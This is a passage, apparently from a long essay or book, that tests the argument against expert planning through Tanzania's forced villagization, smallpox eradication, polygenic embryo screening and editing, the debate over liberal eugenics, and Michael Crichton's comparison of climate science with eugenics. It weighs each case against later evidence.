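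Local officials competed to report the largest numbers. Scott writes that a few truckloads of angry people, left at a site marked with stakes, counted as one village. India's sterilization quotas had a similar weakness.

### What happened to farming

Tanzania's farms produced less food, and the government had to import large amounts. Between 1974 and 1977 the country had a cereal shortage of more than a million tons, according to a passage on the blog Far Outliers (2008). By 1979 about 90 per cent of peasants had moved to the villages, but communal plots supplied only 5 per cent of farm output.

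The food shortages may have had other causes besides the villages. The Citizen's *Tanzania in the 1970s* describes a severe drought in 1973 and 1974 and a crisis in world trade. The large food imports began in 1973, and the order to move came only that December, so it cannot explain the first of them. But an account published by the United Nations University cites the economist Andrew Coulson's finding that rainfall records do not support drought as the explanation for the decade's food shortages.

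Scott gives several reasons to think the moves did much of the damage. About 60 per cent of the new villages were on semi-arid land unsuitable for permanent farming. Many people now lived too far from their fields to guard the crops against pests, and crowding helped spread cholera and cattle diseases. At least one specialist had warned that concentrating people and animals could cause overcrowding and soil erosion.

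The campaign did better at delivering the services it had promised. Carlitz and colleagues, who include Philip Osafo-Kwaako, cite his 2012 thesis, which found that areas with planned villages later had more schooling and better public services but lower consumption. Farmers had moved there on the promise of a higher standard of living. Carlitz and colleagues also compared Tanzanians who had been at primary school during the campaign with people slightly older or younger, in districts with more and fewer planned villages. Those who had attended school during the campaign in the most heavily resettled districts identified more strongly with the nation decades later, which Nyerere would have welcomed. They were also more willing to accept one-party rule and less inclined to hold the government to account.

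### Scott's theory

Scott uses Tanzania, along with Soviet collective farms and planned cities such as Brasília, to explain why well-meant plans end in disaster. He names four conditions and says that a "full-fledged disaster" requires all of them:

1. **A simplified official picture of society.** Governments reduce complicated local arrangements to maps, registers and standard units that they can inspect and tax. Scott calls this making society "legible". Tanzanian officials could count and supervise people in villages far more easily than people on scattered farms.
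2. **Great confidence in scientific planning.** Scott calls this "high modernism" and distinguishes it from science, because its followers do not test their ideas. Tanzanian planners liked straight rows of houses and fields with a single crop, which looked modern to them.
3. **A state able and willing to use force.** Nyerere had the army and a single ruling party.
4. **A public too weak to resist.** The party had banned the one association of villages that openly disagreed with it.

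The first condition is harmless by itself, and Scott says welfare and citizenship depend on it. The second can lead to useful reforms where planners have to negotiate with organized citizens.

These conditions explain how a government can impose a bad plan. Scott argues that such plans are bad because they ignore practical knowledge, which people gain from experience and can seldom write down in full. Tanzanian farmers, for example, often grew coffee among bananas and beans. Agricultural officers told them to plant the crops separately, which made them easier to inspect, though evidence was already accumulating that some mixtures were productive and good for the soil.

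British planners had made a similar mistake in the same country after the Second World War. They intended to clear 3 million acres for peanuts but allowed only nine weeks to survey the land, much of it from the air. By 1950 they had cleared less than a tenth of the area and harvested fewer peanuts than they had planted. Nyerere's government had a well-known local example of what could happen when planners ignored soil and rainfall.

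Some of the other cases are hard to reconcile with Scott's claim that all four conditions are necessary. Sweden and Virginia had elected legislatures while they sterilized people, and lobotomy spread through Britain and the United States, which were also democracies. One reply is that these were not disasters on the scale Scott had in mind. A better reply is that some people in a free country may not be free. Doctors had great power over asylum patients, who had almost no means of resisting, whatever rights other citizens had.

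In *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, the economist Brad DeLong (1999) criticizes Scott for neglecting earlier writers who had made his central argument. DeLong traces it to Friedrich Hayek, whose argument against socialist planning was that useful knowledge is spread among millions of people and no central office can collect it. Scott barely acknowledges this debt, though he says he is not recommending Hayek's free markets. He thinks large companies also impose uniformity if it is profitable.

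This complaint is about who deserves credit for the theory, which doesn't affect whether it is true. DeLong raises a more serious problem when he asks why Scott opens with German foresters, who planted rows of a single species and eventually ruined their forests. Scott could have begun with English farmers, whose systematic experiments led to sustainable crop rotation. The track-record argument depends on how often such schemes fail, and a book about failed schemes can't establish that.

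Scott himself says that central direction suits some tasks, including space exploration, flood control and epidemic control. He says epidemic control needs a centre staffed by experts who receive standard information from hundreds of local units. The campaign against smallpox was organized in much this way.

### The eradication of smallpox

*40 Years without Smallpox* estimates that the disease killed 300 million people in the twentieth century. *Smallpox* (Small, 2011), a review of two books by leaders of the eradication campaign, puts the toll at more than half a billion. In 1959 the World Health Assembly, which governs the World Health Organization (WHO), resolved to eradicate the disease.

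Progress was slow until 1966, when the Assembly set aside $2.4 million for a more intensive programme. *The Role of Research in Viral Disease Eradication and Elimination Programs* describes its two main parts. Each country would vaccinate 80 per cent of its people, and every health unit would report its cases weekly.

Vaccinating 80 per cent of people might seem enough if we assume that vaccinated and unvaccinated people mix evenly. Suppose that each person with smallpox would infect five others if nobody were immune. If vaccination protects four of those five, each case leads to only one more, and with slightly higher coverage the disease dies out. But if the unvaccinated live together, a sick person among them may still infect four or five others.

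*Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* describes smallpox vaccination in Central Java, where a 1969 survey found that more than 95 per cent of the 23 million people had been vaccinated. Yet the region recorded over 1,700 smallpox cases that year, nearly all among the million or so people whom vaccinators had missed. The WHO's experts responded by telling countries to aim for 100 per cent, which critics scorned as impossible. Some vaccinators repeatedly vaccinated the same schoolchildren because the children were easy to reach and vaccinating them raised the "scores".

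Vaccinators were thus meeting their targets much as Tanzanian officials did, by counting what was easy to count. But the smallpox programme also counted cases. Smallpox causes an obvious rash, usually within about two weeks of infection, so outbreaks soon became visible even in regions with excellent vaccination figures. The real aim, to reduce cases to zero and keep them there, was also easy to measure.

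In response, the programme's leaders adopted a new strategy called surveillance and containment. Workers searched for cases, isolated the patients, traced the people they had met, and vaccinated those contacts and their neighbours. A team could therefore stop an outbreak without vaccinating the whole region. *Surveillance and Control Measures during Smallpox Outbreaks* (Kerrod, Geddes and colleagues, 2005) reviewed past outbreaks and concluded that such targeted measures had worked.

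*Smallpox Eradication*, an account that stresses the campaign's African origins, says that the biggest obstacle in India was persuading health officials to stop relying on mass vaccination. Village searches then found thousands of outbreaks missing from official records. At one point more than 150,000 people were looking for cases. Central experts still set the strategy, but the searches let them find out when their picture of the country was wrong.

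India had its last case of smallpox in May 1975, a month before Indira Gandhi declared the Emergency. The last person to catch it naturally was Ali Maow Maalin, in the Somali port of Merca in October 1977. The WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

### Coercion, and what the success shows

The fight against smallpox involved some compulsion. George Washington ordered his troops to be inoculated in 1777, according to *COVID-19 Compulsory Vaccination*. In the final years of the campaign in South Asia, teams sometimes vaccinated people by force.

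Scott's four conditions may be necessary for a disaster, but the Soviet Union shows that they do not guarantee one. It made smallpox vaccination mandatory in 1919 and had eliminated the disease by 1936. In the same period, its government forced peasants onto collective farms and took so much of their grain that millions starved. Both policies came from a dictatorship that had great faith in science and ruled a population that could hardly resist.

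Vaccination and farm planning required different kinds of knowledge. The same vaccine protects people in the mountains and on the coast, and a vaccinator needs to know little about how they live. A farm plan has to suit the soil, the weather and the family doing the work. Soviet officials also had an incentive to ignore bad news about farming, because the state wanted the grain even if the harvest was poor.

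The smallpox campaign therefore counts against the broadest form of the limited-planner argument, because expertise and central direction alone do not predict failure. But the pattern extends beyond eugenics, since with both lobotomy and Tanzania's planned villages, experts promised large benefits on thin evidence to people who had little chance to refuse.

The success of smallpox vaccination does not support Justice Holmes's comparison of sterilization to compulsory vaccination in *Buck v. Bell*. Vaccination protects the recipient as well as other people, and doctors can see within weeks whether it has stopped an outbreak, but neither was true of Carrie Buck's sterilization.

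The smallpox programme met its target completely, but people can still disagree about whether experts chose the right target and whether eradication was the best use of money. *Smallpox and immunisation policies in Argentina* questions whether eradication was the most urgent need of many poor countries, which might have spent more on health workers and clinics. Argentina had already contained the disease through mass vaccination.

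An outsider in 1966 had good reason to doubt the timetable for eradicating smallpox, because seven years of effort had achieved little. But the central claim, that vaccination could eliminate the disease, was easy to check. Doctors had used the vaccine since 1796, and many countries had already used it to eliminate smallpox. Moniz, by contrast, had asked doctors to trust his operation after a few months' experience with twenty patients.

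## Embryo screening and editing: the claim that parental choice removes the danger

During in vitro fertilization (IVF), doctors fertilize eggs in a laboratory, let the embryos grow for several days and transfer one to the womb. Parents often have several embryos to choose from. Some companies now rank embryos by their genes, and others hope to edit those genes. Defenders say these services avoid the wrongs of the old eugenics because parents make the decisions, the state sterilizes nobody and the genetics is sound.

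### How embryo screening works

A clinic can take a few cells from each embryo and read their DNA. This works well for diseases with a single genetic cause. If two carriers of Tay-Sachs disease have five embryos, each embryo has a one in four chance of having the disease. The chance that all five have it is (1/4)⁵, or about one in a thousand, so the parents can almost always find an embryo without the disease.

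Intelligence, height and the risk of heart disease depend on thousands of genetic variants, most with a tiny effect. Researchers estimate these effects by comparing the DNA of large numbers of people. A company can then add them up to give each embryo a polygenic score:

score = b₁g₁ + b₂g₂ + … + bₙgₙ

where each g is the number of copies of a variant that the embryo has (0, 1 or 2), and each b is the estimated effect of one copy.

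D'Agostino (2026), in *Optimized Offspring*, reports that Genomic Prediction began selling the first such test in 2019. Orchid Health charges $2,500 per embryo, on top of about $15,000 for an IVF cycle. Nucleus Genomics sells screening and IVF together for about $40,000. A picture of its app lists a child's "most likely traits", including hazel eyes, average muscle strength and "IQ: +2 points".

In December 2025 two committees of the American Society for Reproductive Medicine, the professional body for fertility doctors, concluded that polygenic screening was unproven and that clinics should not yet offer it. Nucleus describes its service as "built on validated, peer-reviewed research". Both statements could be true, because a score can predict differences among adults even if no one has shown that it helps parents choose an embryo.

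### What parents could gain from five embryos

Suppose a score explains 10 per cent of the variation in IQ. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, so its variance is 225, and the score accounts for 22.5 of this. Only about half of that variation occurs between embryos of the same parents, so their predicted IQs have a variance of about 11.25, or a standard deviation of 3.35 points. The highest of five random values from a bell curve is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. Choosing the top embryo of five would therefore add 1.16 × 3.35, or about 3.9 points, compared with choosing at random.

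The same method works for a disease that affects 1 per cent of people, if those with the highest overall risk become ill and the score explains 10 per cent of the variation in risk.

| Embryos to choose from | Expected gain in IQ points | Children per 10,000 who develop the disease |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 67 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 55 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 44 |
| 10 | 5.2 | 33 |

Parents choosing among five embryos can't count on getting both the best IQ score and the lowest disease risk. If the two scores are unrelated, the same embryo will have both only one time in five.

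The IQ gain is also small compared with the differences that the score cannot predict. If siblings' IQs have a correlation of one half, the chosen child's IQ would have a 95 per cent chance of falling between about 16 points below and 24 points above the average the parents could have expected without screening. It would have a 35 per cent chance of falling below that average. Parents who do not know this range can learn little from a figure such as "+2 points".

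A company with these results could truthfully advertise that choosing among five embryos cuts the risk of the disease by 56 per cent. But even without screening, 99 in 100 children would not get the disease. To prevent one case, about 180 couples would have to screen five embryos each, which would cost about $2.2 million in total at Orchid's price. That price also covers screening for other diseases, so the total overstates the cost of preventing any one of them.

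The example is optimistic in other ways. It assumes that the chosen embryo leads to a birth. If it does not, the parents must use the second-ranked embryo, with an expected gain of only 1.7 IQ points. It also assumes that the score works as well between siblings as between strangers. Some scores partly reflect differences between families, such as parents' education, which siblings share. Overlooking this is a subtler version of Galton's mistake with Londoners' earnings. If the score explained 5 per cent of the variation instead of 10, the gain from five embryos would fall to 2.8 points.

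Nobody can yet check these predictions against the children's health. The test first went on sale in 2019, so the oldest children are still in primary school, and most of the diseases appear in adulthood.

### Editing embryos

Conventional CRISPR editing cuts both strands of the DNA and relies on the cell to repair the break. Human embryos often repair such breaks badly and can lose part or all of a chromosome. Base editing uses an altered version of CRISPR that nicks one strand and changes a single DNA letter into another.

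In June 2026 a team led by the Columbia University geneticist Dieter Egli published a preprint, *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations* (Jerabek, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The team targeted PCSK9, a gene that affects cholesterol, and HBG1 and HBG2, which help make fetal haemoglobin. They chose these genes because researchers had already studied how to edit them in other cells.

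None of the 19 embryos that the team injected with the editor as RNA developed past the first few cell divisions, but 8 of the 25 injected with it as a protein reached the later stages. In a sample of 77 cells from protein-injected embryos, 61 per cent had the intended change in both copies of the gene, 23 per cent had it in one copy and 16 per cent in neither. The team found no large deletions at the target sites, although these were common in embryos edited with conventional CRISPR.

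However, seven of the nine embryos that the team checked cell by cell were mosaics, meaning that their cells did not all carry the same edits. Each fertilized egg had already copied its chromosomes when the team injected it, so the editor had to change four copies of PCSK9. If the editor misses one, some of the embryo's cells will inherit the unedited copy. A clinic that tests a few cells therefore cannot be sure that the others carry the same edits.

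The version published in *Nature* three months later, on 9 September, was less reassuring. According to AZoLifeSciences' *Advanced Gene Editing Provides Essential Tool for Studying Early Human Embryonic Development* (2026), it reported that base editing did sometimes delete large pieces of chromosomes, though far less often than conventional CRISPR. Base editing also changed other places in the genome as the embryos grew. Egli said it "is currently not possible" to use the method safely to help people have healthy children.

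Scientists therefore found this fault before any doctor tried to start a pregnancy with the method. Lobotomy, by contrast, had spread to thousands of patients on the basis of Moniz's short reports. The team also published this unfavorable result despite its commercial ties. Nathan Treff, a co-author, is chief clinical officer of Nucleus, and Zimmer (2026) reported in the *New York Times* that the company would support the next stage of the work. The federal government does not fund research on human embryos.

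Egli added that editing is "not the method of choice" when a safer technology can prevent a disease. For most couples at risk of a single-gene disease, screening is that technology, as the Tay-Sachs example shows. Editing would help the few couples who cannot produce a healthy embryo, and Treff hopes it would also let others use embryos they would otherwise discard. Editing might appeal to a much larger group of parents who want traits none of their embryos has. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* that Alexis Komor, a gene-editing researcher in San Diego, called the study a "gateway to embryo editing to do enhancements".

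### The companies and the law

Several start-ups want to offer embryo editing. Bootstrap Bio intends to remove inherited diseases or enhance desirable traits, according to Bloomberg's *‘Superbabies’ Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing Push* (2025). Preventive, which has funding from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says it aims only to prevent severe disease and is still doing preclinical research.

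Another entrepreneur, Cathy Tie, told NPR (2025) that her company would edit embryos "in the light, with transparency and with good intentions". She had deliberately named it Manhattan Project, after the programme that built the atomic bomb, and later renamed it Manhattan Genomics. Undark (2026) reported that it closed in March 2026 because of what Tie described as "co-founder conflict", and that she started another company, Origin Genomics, with a similar aim. Nobody has accused Manhattan Genomics of harming a patient, but an assurance about the founders' intentions was of little use once they had parted. Chesterton had made this complaint about such promises.

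American rules prohibit editing embryos that could become babies. *Build-A-Baby*, in Viterbi Conversations in Ethics, explains that the Food and Drug Administration cannot review a proposed trial. Most other countries also prohibit such editing, explicitly or in effect. In May 2025, three organizations representing researchers and companies in cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium.

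These rules may not last or reach everyone. Some observers told NPR that the Trump administration might relax them because it supports IVF and dislikes regulation. Preventive has looked for sites abroad, including in the United Arab Emirates. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first births from edited embryos, which he had altered to resist HIV. A Chinese court later jailed him, but three children had already been born.

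Polygenic screening faces no comparable barrier in the United States. The fertility doctors' society can advise clinics against it, but companies already sell it.

### Liberal eugenics

The philosopher Nicholas Agar defended parents' right to choose their children's genes in *Liberal Eugenics* (2004). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that a liberal state should not impose one view of the good life, so parents with different values should be free to make different choices. But he would allow only changes that would help a child whatever life they later chose, and that did not strengthen prejudice. Parents could not, for example, lighten a child's skin to protect the child from racism, because this would make racism harder to overcome.

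Julian Savulescu, another philosopher, thinks that parents who screen their embryos have a moral duty to choose the one with the best chance of the best life. Even mild asthma would be a reason to prefer a different embryo. He opposes legal compulsion, but thinks the state could encourage parents through education and publicity, as it encourages people not to smoke. Savulescu and his colleague Guy Kahane would not restrict choices of sex or skin colour to fight prejudice, because they think society should deal with injustice in other ways.

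Agar and Savulescu give opposite answers about skin colour, and both cause problems for a defence based on parental choice. If Agar is right, someone has to decide which choices strengthen prejudice and forbid them. If Savulescu is right, thousands of parents may separately do what a racist government would have wanted. The philosopher Robert Sparrow has raised this dilemma as an objection to liberal eugenics in general.

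Some defenders have also brought back the public goals that liberal eugenics was supposed to leave out. Jakob Elster argues that parents should have the child whose life would add most value to the world. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), Savulescu and Ingmar Persson call for research into making people less selfish and aggressive, perhaps by genetic means, to help humanity survive climate change and weapons of mass destruction. If survival depended on this, it would be hard to leave the decision to parents who might refuse.

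### Genomic emancipation

*Genomic emancipation contra eugenics* starts with a hypothetical government that pays only light-skinned people to have children. The government would not use force or stop anyone else from having children, but the policy would plainly be eugenic and wrong. The writer concludes that coercion cannot be the only thing wrong with eugenics.

The essay traces the fault to an idea it calls the "Eugenical Maxim". On this view, some traits are good for children and others are bad. Because there are so many children, the total effect is extremely important, so "we" should do everything possible to give them the good traits. The mistake is in the "we", which lets one group apply its judgement to everyone. The writer compares this to speech. Some things are better to say than others, but that does not mean the government needs a ministry to make people say the better ones.

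The alternative is to let parents decide on behalf of their own children, with further norms to protect that choice:

- A government may subsidize reprogenetics for everyone but not reward particular choices. It could give all parents vouchers, for example, but not vouchers for having children without autism.
- Clinics should let parents consider traits separately. If they offer only a single "health index", whoever designed the index has in effect chosen for everyone.
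- Clinics should keep parents' choices private, and genetic counsellors should inform parents without steering them.
- There should be many competing providers, if necessary through antitrust law, so that no owner could control the genes of a whole population.
- Everyone should pay special attention to what the children themselves later say, and be willing to change the rules.

These norms are a more thorough repair than Strode's because they address the beliefs that made officials want to sterilize people. Some of these norms would rule out practices that consent alone permits.

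The proposal is weakest on enforcement, because for now its norms are mostly advice that a clinic can ignore. The writer regards distrust of the state as a basic principle, but rules on privacy, discrimination and monopolies need a state to enforce them. The writer also suggests that the Deaf community might vote on whether parents may deliberately have a deaf child, but admits that this conflicts with parents' liberty. There is no firm answer to parents who make their sons very tall for an advantage that disappears if everyone does the same. The writer also concedes that better technology would give an authoritarian government more reason to impose its own choices.

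### Pressure from the market and from other parents

Parents can feel pressure even if no official threatens them. The sociologist Troy Duster warned in *Backdoor to Eugenics* (1990) that many private choices, shaped by the same prejudices, could produce much the same result as a state programme. Free choices can be very uniform, as studies suggest that 80 to 90 per cent of parents end a pregnancy after a prenatal diagnosis of certain disorders. This does not prove that anyone pressured them, since many couples may have had the same good reasons.

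Sellers have an interest in making parents feel they ought to screen. The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, points to Nucleus's subway advertisements with the slogan "have a better baby". It adds that whether such optimization is possible hardly matters commercially, because "snake oil has been profitable for years". Savulescu and Kahane hold that other people may rightly disapprove of parents who fail to choose the best child, a view that would add to the pressure.

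Governments also still influence some reproductive decisions. American judges have offered women long-acting contraception as a condition of probation, and some states have considered tying it to welfare payments. These arrangements don't involve embryo screening, but they resemble Sweden's pressured consent. They show that a government can respect reproductive choice in general and still bargain over it with people who depend on the state.

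### Disability and the child's own freedom

Many disabled people object to the message that screening seems to send, which one writer summed up as "We do not want any more like you". Defenders reply that people can value a disabled person and still prefer that a future child not have the disability, just as they can treat an illness without despising the patient. The reply is logically sound, but disabled people who see their condition as part of who they are may find the distinction hard to accept.

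Other disability advocates worry more about the information parents receive. Chris Kaposy, who supports abortion rights, argues that many parents end pregnancies involving Down syndrome because doctors and the public underestimate how good life with the condition can be. This objection is easier to act on, because clinics could give parents accurate accounts from families, and researchers could test whether parents then understood the condition better. The objection also applies to polygenic screening, where a company chooses which traits to list and which end of each scale to present as desirable.

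The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected that children can later reconsider how their parents raised them, but cannot respond to a genetic design in the same way. They may see themselves as something their parents made, and feel less responsible for their own lives. Defenders reply that parents already shape children with schools and piano lessons, and that a child with genes for athletic ability can still refuse to become an athlete. Erik Malmqvist answers that teaching involves a long exchange in which the child can respond, whereas an embryo cannot.

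Habermas's objection is stronger against editing than against today's polygenic screening. Selecting an embryo by its score adds three or four IQ points on average, in a range of about forty, which is too little to count as designing a child. But parents who have paid $40,000 for a child with a favourable forecast may expect more than screening can deliver, and blame the child for falling short.

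### Genes with more than one effect

Choosing genes for one trait can change others, because a single gene often has several effects. One copy of the sickle-cell variant protects against malaria, while two copies cause a serious blood disease. A planner who knew only about the disease would see no reason to keep the variant. The Hastings Center notes that scientists do not yet understand many of the ways genes interact with one another and with the environment.

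Philosophers have also questioned whether parents would know which traits to choose. Frances Kamm suggests that parents might lack the imagination to choose well. Parents who wanted a classical composer, for example, would not have thought to ask for one of the Beatles, because that kind of music did not yet exist. Agar wonders whether an IQ of 160 would give a child a better life than a more moderate IQ would.

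Screening limits the damage from such mistakes, because parents can choose only among embryos they might have had anyway. Editing removes this limit. The HBG change in the Columbia experiments copies a variant that some people have naturally, so doctors can study its effects in adults. The PCSK9 change has a similar effect to natural mutations, but scientists know of no one who carries that exact change.

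### Unequal access and the return of the state

Only people who can afford IVF can use these services. If the technology worked well, rich families could add genetic advantages to the ones they already have. Ronald Green, who defends parental choice, expects prices to fall as they have for other inventions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that IVF has existed for decades and is still far from cheap. Today's scores offer only small gains, so this inequality is less urgent than it sounds, though a family could still waste a great deal of money.

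Public funding would make access fairer, but it would bring the state back into the decision. The government would have to decide which conditions to cover, and if it also pays for lifelong care, it has a financial reason to want fewer disabled children. Virginia's hospital board and the German government both used the cost of care to justify sterilization. Sparrow argues that a state that believed parents had a duty to enhance their children might feel obliged to offer incentives and run campaigns, even if it never forced anyone.

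The essay's rule on neutral subsidies is meant to prevent this. The rule would be hard to keep, since most taxpayers would probably accept vouchers to prevent Tay-Sachs but not to increase height, and someone would have to draw the line. Today's parents also can't guarantee that a later government will respect the rule. Prussia's officials drafted a law requiring consent, and about a year later a dictatorship removed that requirement.

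### What parental choice repairs and what it leaves open

Parental choice removes the worst feature of the old programmes, which was compulsion. A superintendent had Carrie Buck sterilised because he wanted it done. A woman who uses Orchid or Nucleus to screen her embryos keeps her ability to have children, can stop at any time, and is trying to benefit her own child. These differences matter even if the objections to liberal eugenics are sound.

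But the old programmes also relied on weak evidence, and choice does not cure that. How much of the problem remains depends on the technique:

| | Single-gene screening | Polygenic screening | Embryo editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of benefit | Strong where the test is reliable | Unproven, according to the American Society for Reproductive Medicine | None yet from a safe clinical use |
| When mistakes would appear | Often in early childhood | Often decades later | At birth, later in life or in the next generation |
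| Main cost of a mistake | A child with the disease | Wasted money and false hopes | An injury that the embryo did not have before |

The genetics behind screening for Tay-Sachs is sound, as anyone can check, and Dor Yeshorim relied on it. The claim that the genetics is sound is much weaker for IQ, and the people making it earn money from each test. This fits the limited-planner argument, with a company in the planner's place. Parents can refuse to buy the test, but they have little basis for judging a score that even its designers can't check until the children grow up.

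Editing raises a further difficulty because the person who would suffer from a mistake is not the one who consents. The Stanford bioethicist Hank Greely told NPR's *The tech behind genetically modified babies is getting a reboot* (2025) that Silicon Valley's habit of moving fast and breaking things was especially dangerous in reproduction, where "the things you are breaking are babies". A parent's consent protects the parent's freedom, but it protects an edited child no better than a guardian's consent protected many of the people sterilized in Virginia and Japan, unless the parent has better evidence than those guardians did, and Egli's team has so far advised parents that they do not.

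## Eugenics as an argument against expert consensus: the climate dispute

It will take decades to learn whether polygenic scores work as their sellers promise. But critics of climate science began citing the history of eugenics against it in the 1990s, and we can check their doubts against the temperatures measured since then.

### Crichton's essay

Michael Crichton (1942–2008), the American author of *Jurassic Park*, trained as a doctor before he became a novelist. He published the essay *Why Politicized Science Is Dangerous* as an appendix to *State of Fear* (2004), a thriller in which environmentalists stage natural disasters to frighten the public about global warming. The essay argues as follows:

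1. A new theory warns of a crisis and offers a way out.
2. Leading scientists, politicians and celebrities support the theory, foundations pay for research, and states pass laws.
3. Supporters shout down their opponents or call them ignorant.
4. The theory proves false, but only after policies based on it have led to millions of deaths.
5. Climate science now has the same kind of support and treats its critics in the same way.

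Crichton reveals only after the fourth step that the theory was eugenics. He then says that eugenics had no scientific basis, that vague terms such as "feeble-minded" disguised a social programme as a scientific one, and that scientists never mounted a sustained protest. He doesn't claim to have shown that global warming is false. "I am not arguing that global warming is the same as eugenics," he writes, but he considers the similarities deep and thinks mixing science with politics is dangerous.

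Some scientists agreed with him. Richard Lindzen, a climate scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had made the same comparison in 1996. In *Global Warming, the Politicization of Science, and Michael Crichton's State of Fear* (2005), the geoscientist David Deming accused some researchers of trying to erase a medieval warm period from the record. A commentary from FEE, a free-market foundation, argued that every government grant makes a scientist want another, which discourages unwelcome findings.

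The essay also reached politicians. *Bad Fiction, Worse Science*, a review of the novel in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that Senator James Inhofe called the novel required reading for his committee, which invited Crichton to testify about climate science. In 2007 an opinion article in The Washington Times called the comparison brilliant.

Crichton's history is unreliable in places. He wrote that later eugenicists went far beyond anything Galton intended, but Galton had called for "stern compulsion". He was also surprised that so few people had objected, but geneticists, doctors, members of parliament and the Catholic Church had all done so.

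### His doubts and the replies

In an author's message at the end of the novel, Crichton accepted that carbon dioxide was increasing, probably because of human activity, but said nobody knew how much of the warming was natural. He thought any forecast was a guess because climate models disagreed by 400 per cent, and he gave a mock-precise guess of his own, 0.812436 °C of warming over the next century. He suspected that people affected the climate mainly through their use of land. He wanted the models to predict temperatures accurately for ten years, or preferably twenty, before governments adopted expensive policies.

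Within days of the book's publication, the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt replied in *Michael Crichton's State of Confusion* (2004). He explained that the widely quoted forecasts for 2100 differed mainly because they assumed different levels of future emissions. When modellers all assumed a doubling of carbon dioxide, their results ranged only from about 2.5 to 4 °C of warming. Crichton had mistaken uncertainty about what people would do for ignorance of how the climate works.

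A character in the novel also suggests that thermometers show warming because cities have grown up around them. Researchers had already tested this explanation. Wind disperses a city's heat, so if cities caused the trend, windy days should show less warming than still ones. Schmidt cited a 2004 study that found almost no difference. The oceans, which have no cities, were warming too.

Another character says that James Hansen, the NASA scientist who warned Congress about global warming in 1988, had overestimated it by 300 per cent. Hansen had published three scenarios and called the middle one the most likely. The 300 per cent figure came from Patrick Michaels, a critic who showed Congress Hansen's graph in 1998 with the two lower curves removed. Hansen complained that Crichton had accepted this version uncritically. Schmidt worked at the institute that Hansen directed, so he was not neutral,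 but anyone could check his account against the original graph.

Schmidt dismissed the comparison with eugenics as "a rather curious train of logic", since it seemed to condemn any research that universities and foundations supported. This is a good objection to the fifth step, because the smallpox campaign also had eminent supporters, public money and critics who thought its aims impossible. If true and false theories attract famous supporters equally often, that support is not evidence for or against a theory. Crichton gave readers a reason to judge the evidence rather than the fame of a theory's supporters, but he didn't show that they should expect the evidence to be bad.

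### The warming since 2004

Evidence from two sources counts against Crichton's doubts. RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons*, a page that climate scientists update every year, compares old forecasts with the temperatures measured since. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much of the warming people have caused.

| Claim in *State of Fear* | Evidence by 2026 |
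|---|---|
| The world will warm by about 0.8 °C in a century | It has warmed by 0.23 °C per decade since 1984, a rate that would take 35 years to reach 0.8 °C (RealClimate) |
| Nobody knows how much of the warming is man-made | People caused about 1.24 °C of the 1.26 °C of warming up to 2016–25 (Forster and colleagues) |
| Land use is probably the main human influence | Greenhouse gases alone would have caused over 1.5 °C, and other human influences together had a cooling effect (Forster and colleagues) |
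| Hansen's 1988 forecast was 300 per cent too high | His middle scenario had a trend of 0.29 °C per decade, about 26 per cent too high (RealClimate) |

The climate models available when Crichton wrote can now be checked against twenty years of later temperatures. In Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations*, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather compares models from about 2004 with temperatures up to 2025. They match the trend since 1970 almost exactly, but this test is generous because modellers already knew the temperatures for most of the first 34 years. Since the early 2000s the world has warmed faster than nearly all of those models predicted, so a strict judge could say that they failed Crichton's test. However, Crichton's own guess was much lower than the models' predictions, and therefore less accurate.

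Hausfather cautions that natural swings in the climate may explain part of the recent acceleration. They can also contribute to single hot years. The European Union's climate service said in November that 2026 was virtually certain to be more than 1.5 °C warmer than pre-industrial times, as 2024 had been, according to Xinhua's *2026 virtually certain to exceed 1.5-degree Celsius warming threshold* (2026). An exceptionally strong El Niño, a natural warming of the Pacific, contributed to the heat in 2026. But according to WMO's *State of the Climate Update for COP31* (2026), the past twelve years are expected to be the twelve warmest on record. El Niño comes and goes, so it can't explain such a long run of warm years.

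Lindzen used the history of eugenics to predict that alarm about the climate would soon end. The Cato Institute reports his remark that eugenics and Lysenkoism, a Soviet campaign against genetics, had each lasted about thirty years. Alarm about the climate began in 1988, so thirty years ended in 2018. Measurements since then have strengthened the case for warming.

Waiting twenty years for better evidence would also do harm. Ekwurzel (2005), in *Crichton Thriller State of Fear*, pointed out that about a quarter of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels stays in the air for thousands of years. Forster and colleagues estimate that each 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the world by about 0.45 °C. People now emit about 42 billion tonnes a year, and twenty years at 40 billion would add about 0.36 °C. No policy could have prevented all of this warming, but the effects of doing nothing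 can be as hard to reverse as the effects of acting. Virginia, by contrast, could have waited twenty years to sterilize anyone without doing lasting harm.

### What the comparison left out

The evidence for the two theories was very different. Eugenicists relied heavily on family histories in which field workers decided who counted as feeble-minded, often without testing them. Climate scientists use thermometers, and several groups analyse the readings separately. NASA's *Global Temperature* draws on more than 25,000 weather stations, along with ships and buoys, and corrects for the heat of cities. Crichton complained that the new movement also used vague terms, but his examples, "sustainability" and "generational justice", are terms people use to argue about policy, and measuring temperature doesn't require them.

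Climate scientists also treated criticism differently. Ekwurzel describes how early satellite data showed little warming, which seemed to support the sceptics. Researchers then found that the instruments were picking up colder air from higher in the atmosphere, and once they corrected for this, the satellite data matched the thermometer readings. In the 2010s researchers openly discussed why the world had warmed more slowly between 1998 and 2012 than models predicted. They traced part of the gap to a switch from ships to buoys for measuring sea temperatures. Eugenicists were much slower to deal with criticism. David Heron attacked the methods of American family studies in 1913, but Fisher was still using Goddard's data in 1924.

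Naomi Oreskes discusses eugenics in *Why Trust Science?* (2019) as a case where scientists seemed to agree and were wrong. According to a review in Technology and Society, she argues that there were warning signs at the time, so people can have more confidence in a theory that lacks them. A reviewer in Australian Book Review found such arguments "at best ineffective". Dissent alone is a poor warning sign, because Lindzen and Deming dissented from climate science too. It is more useful to ask whether anyone tested the dissenters' objections and what the results were.

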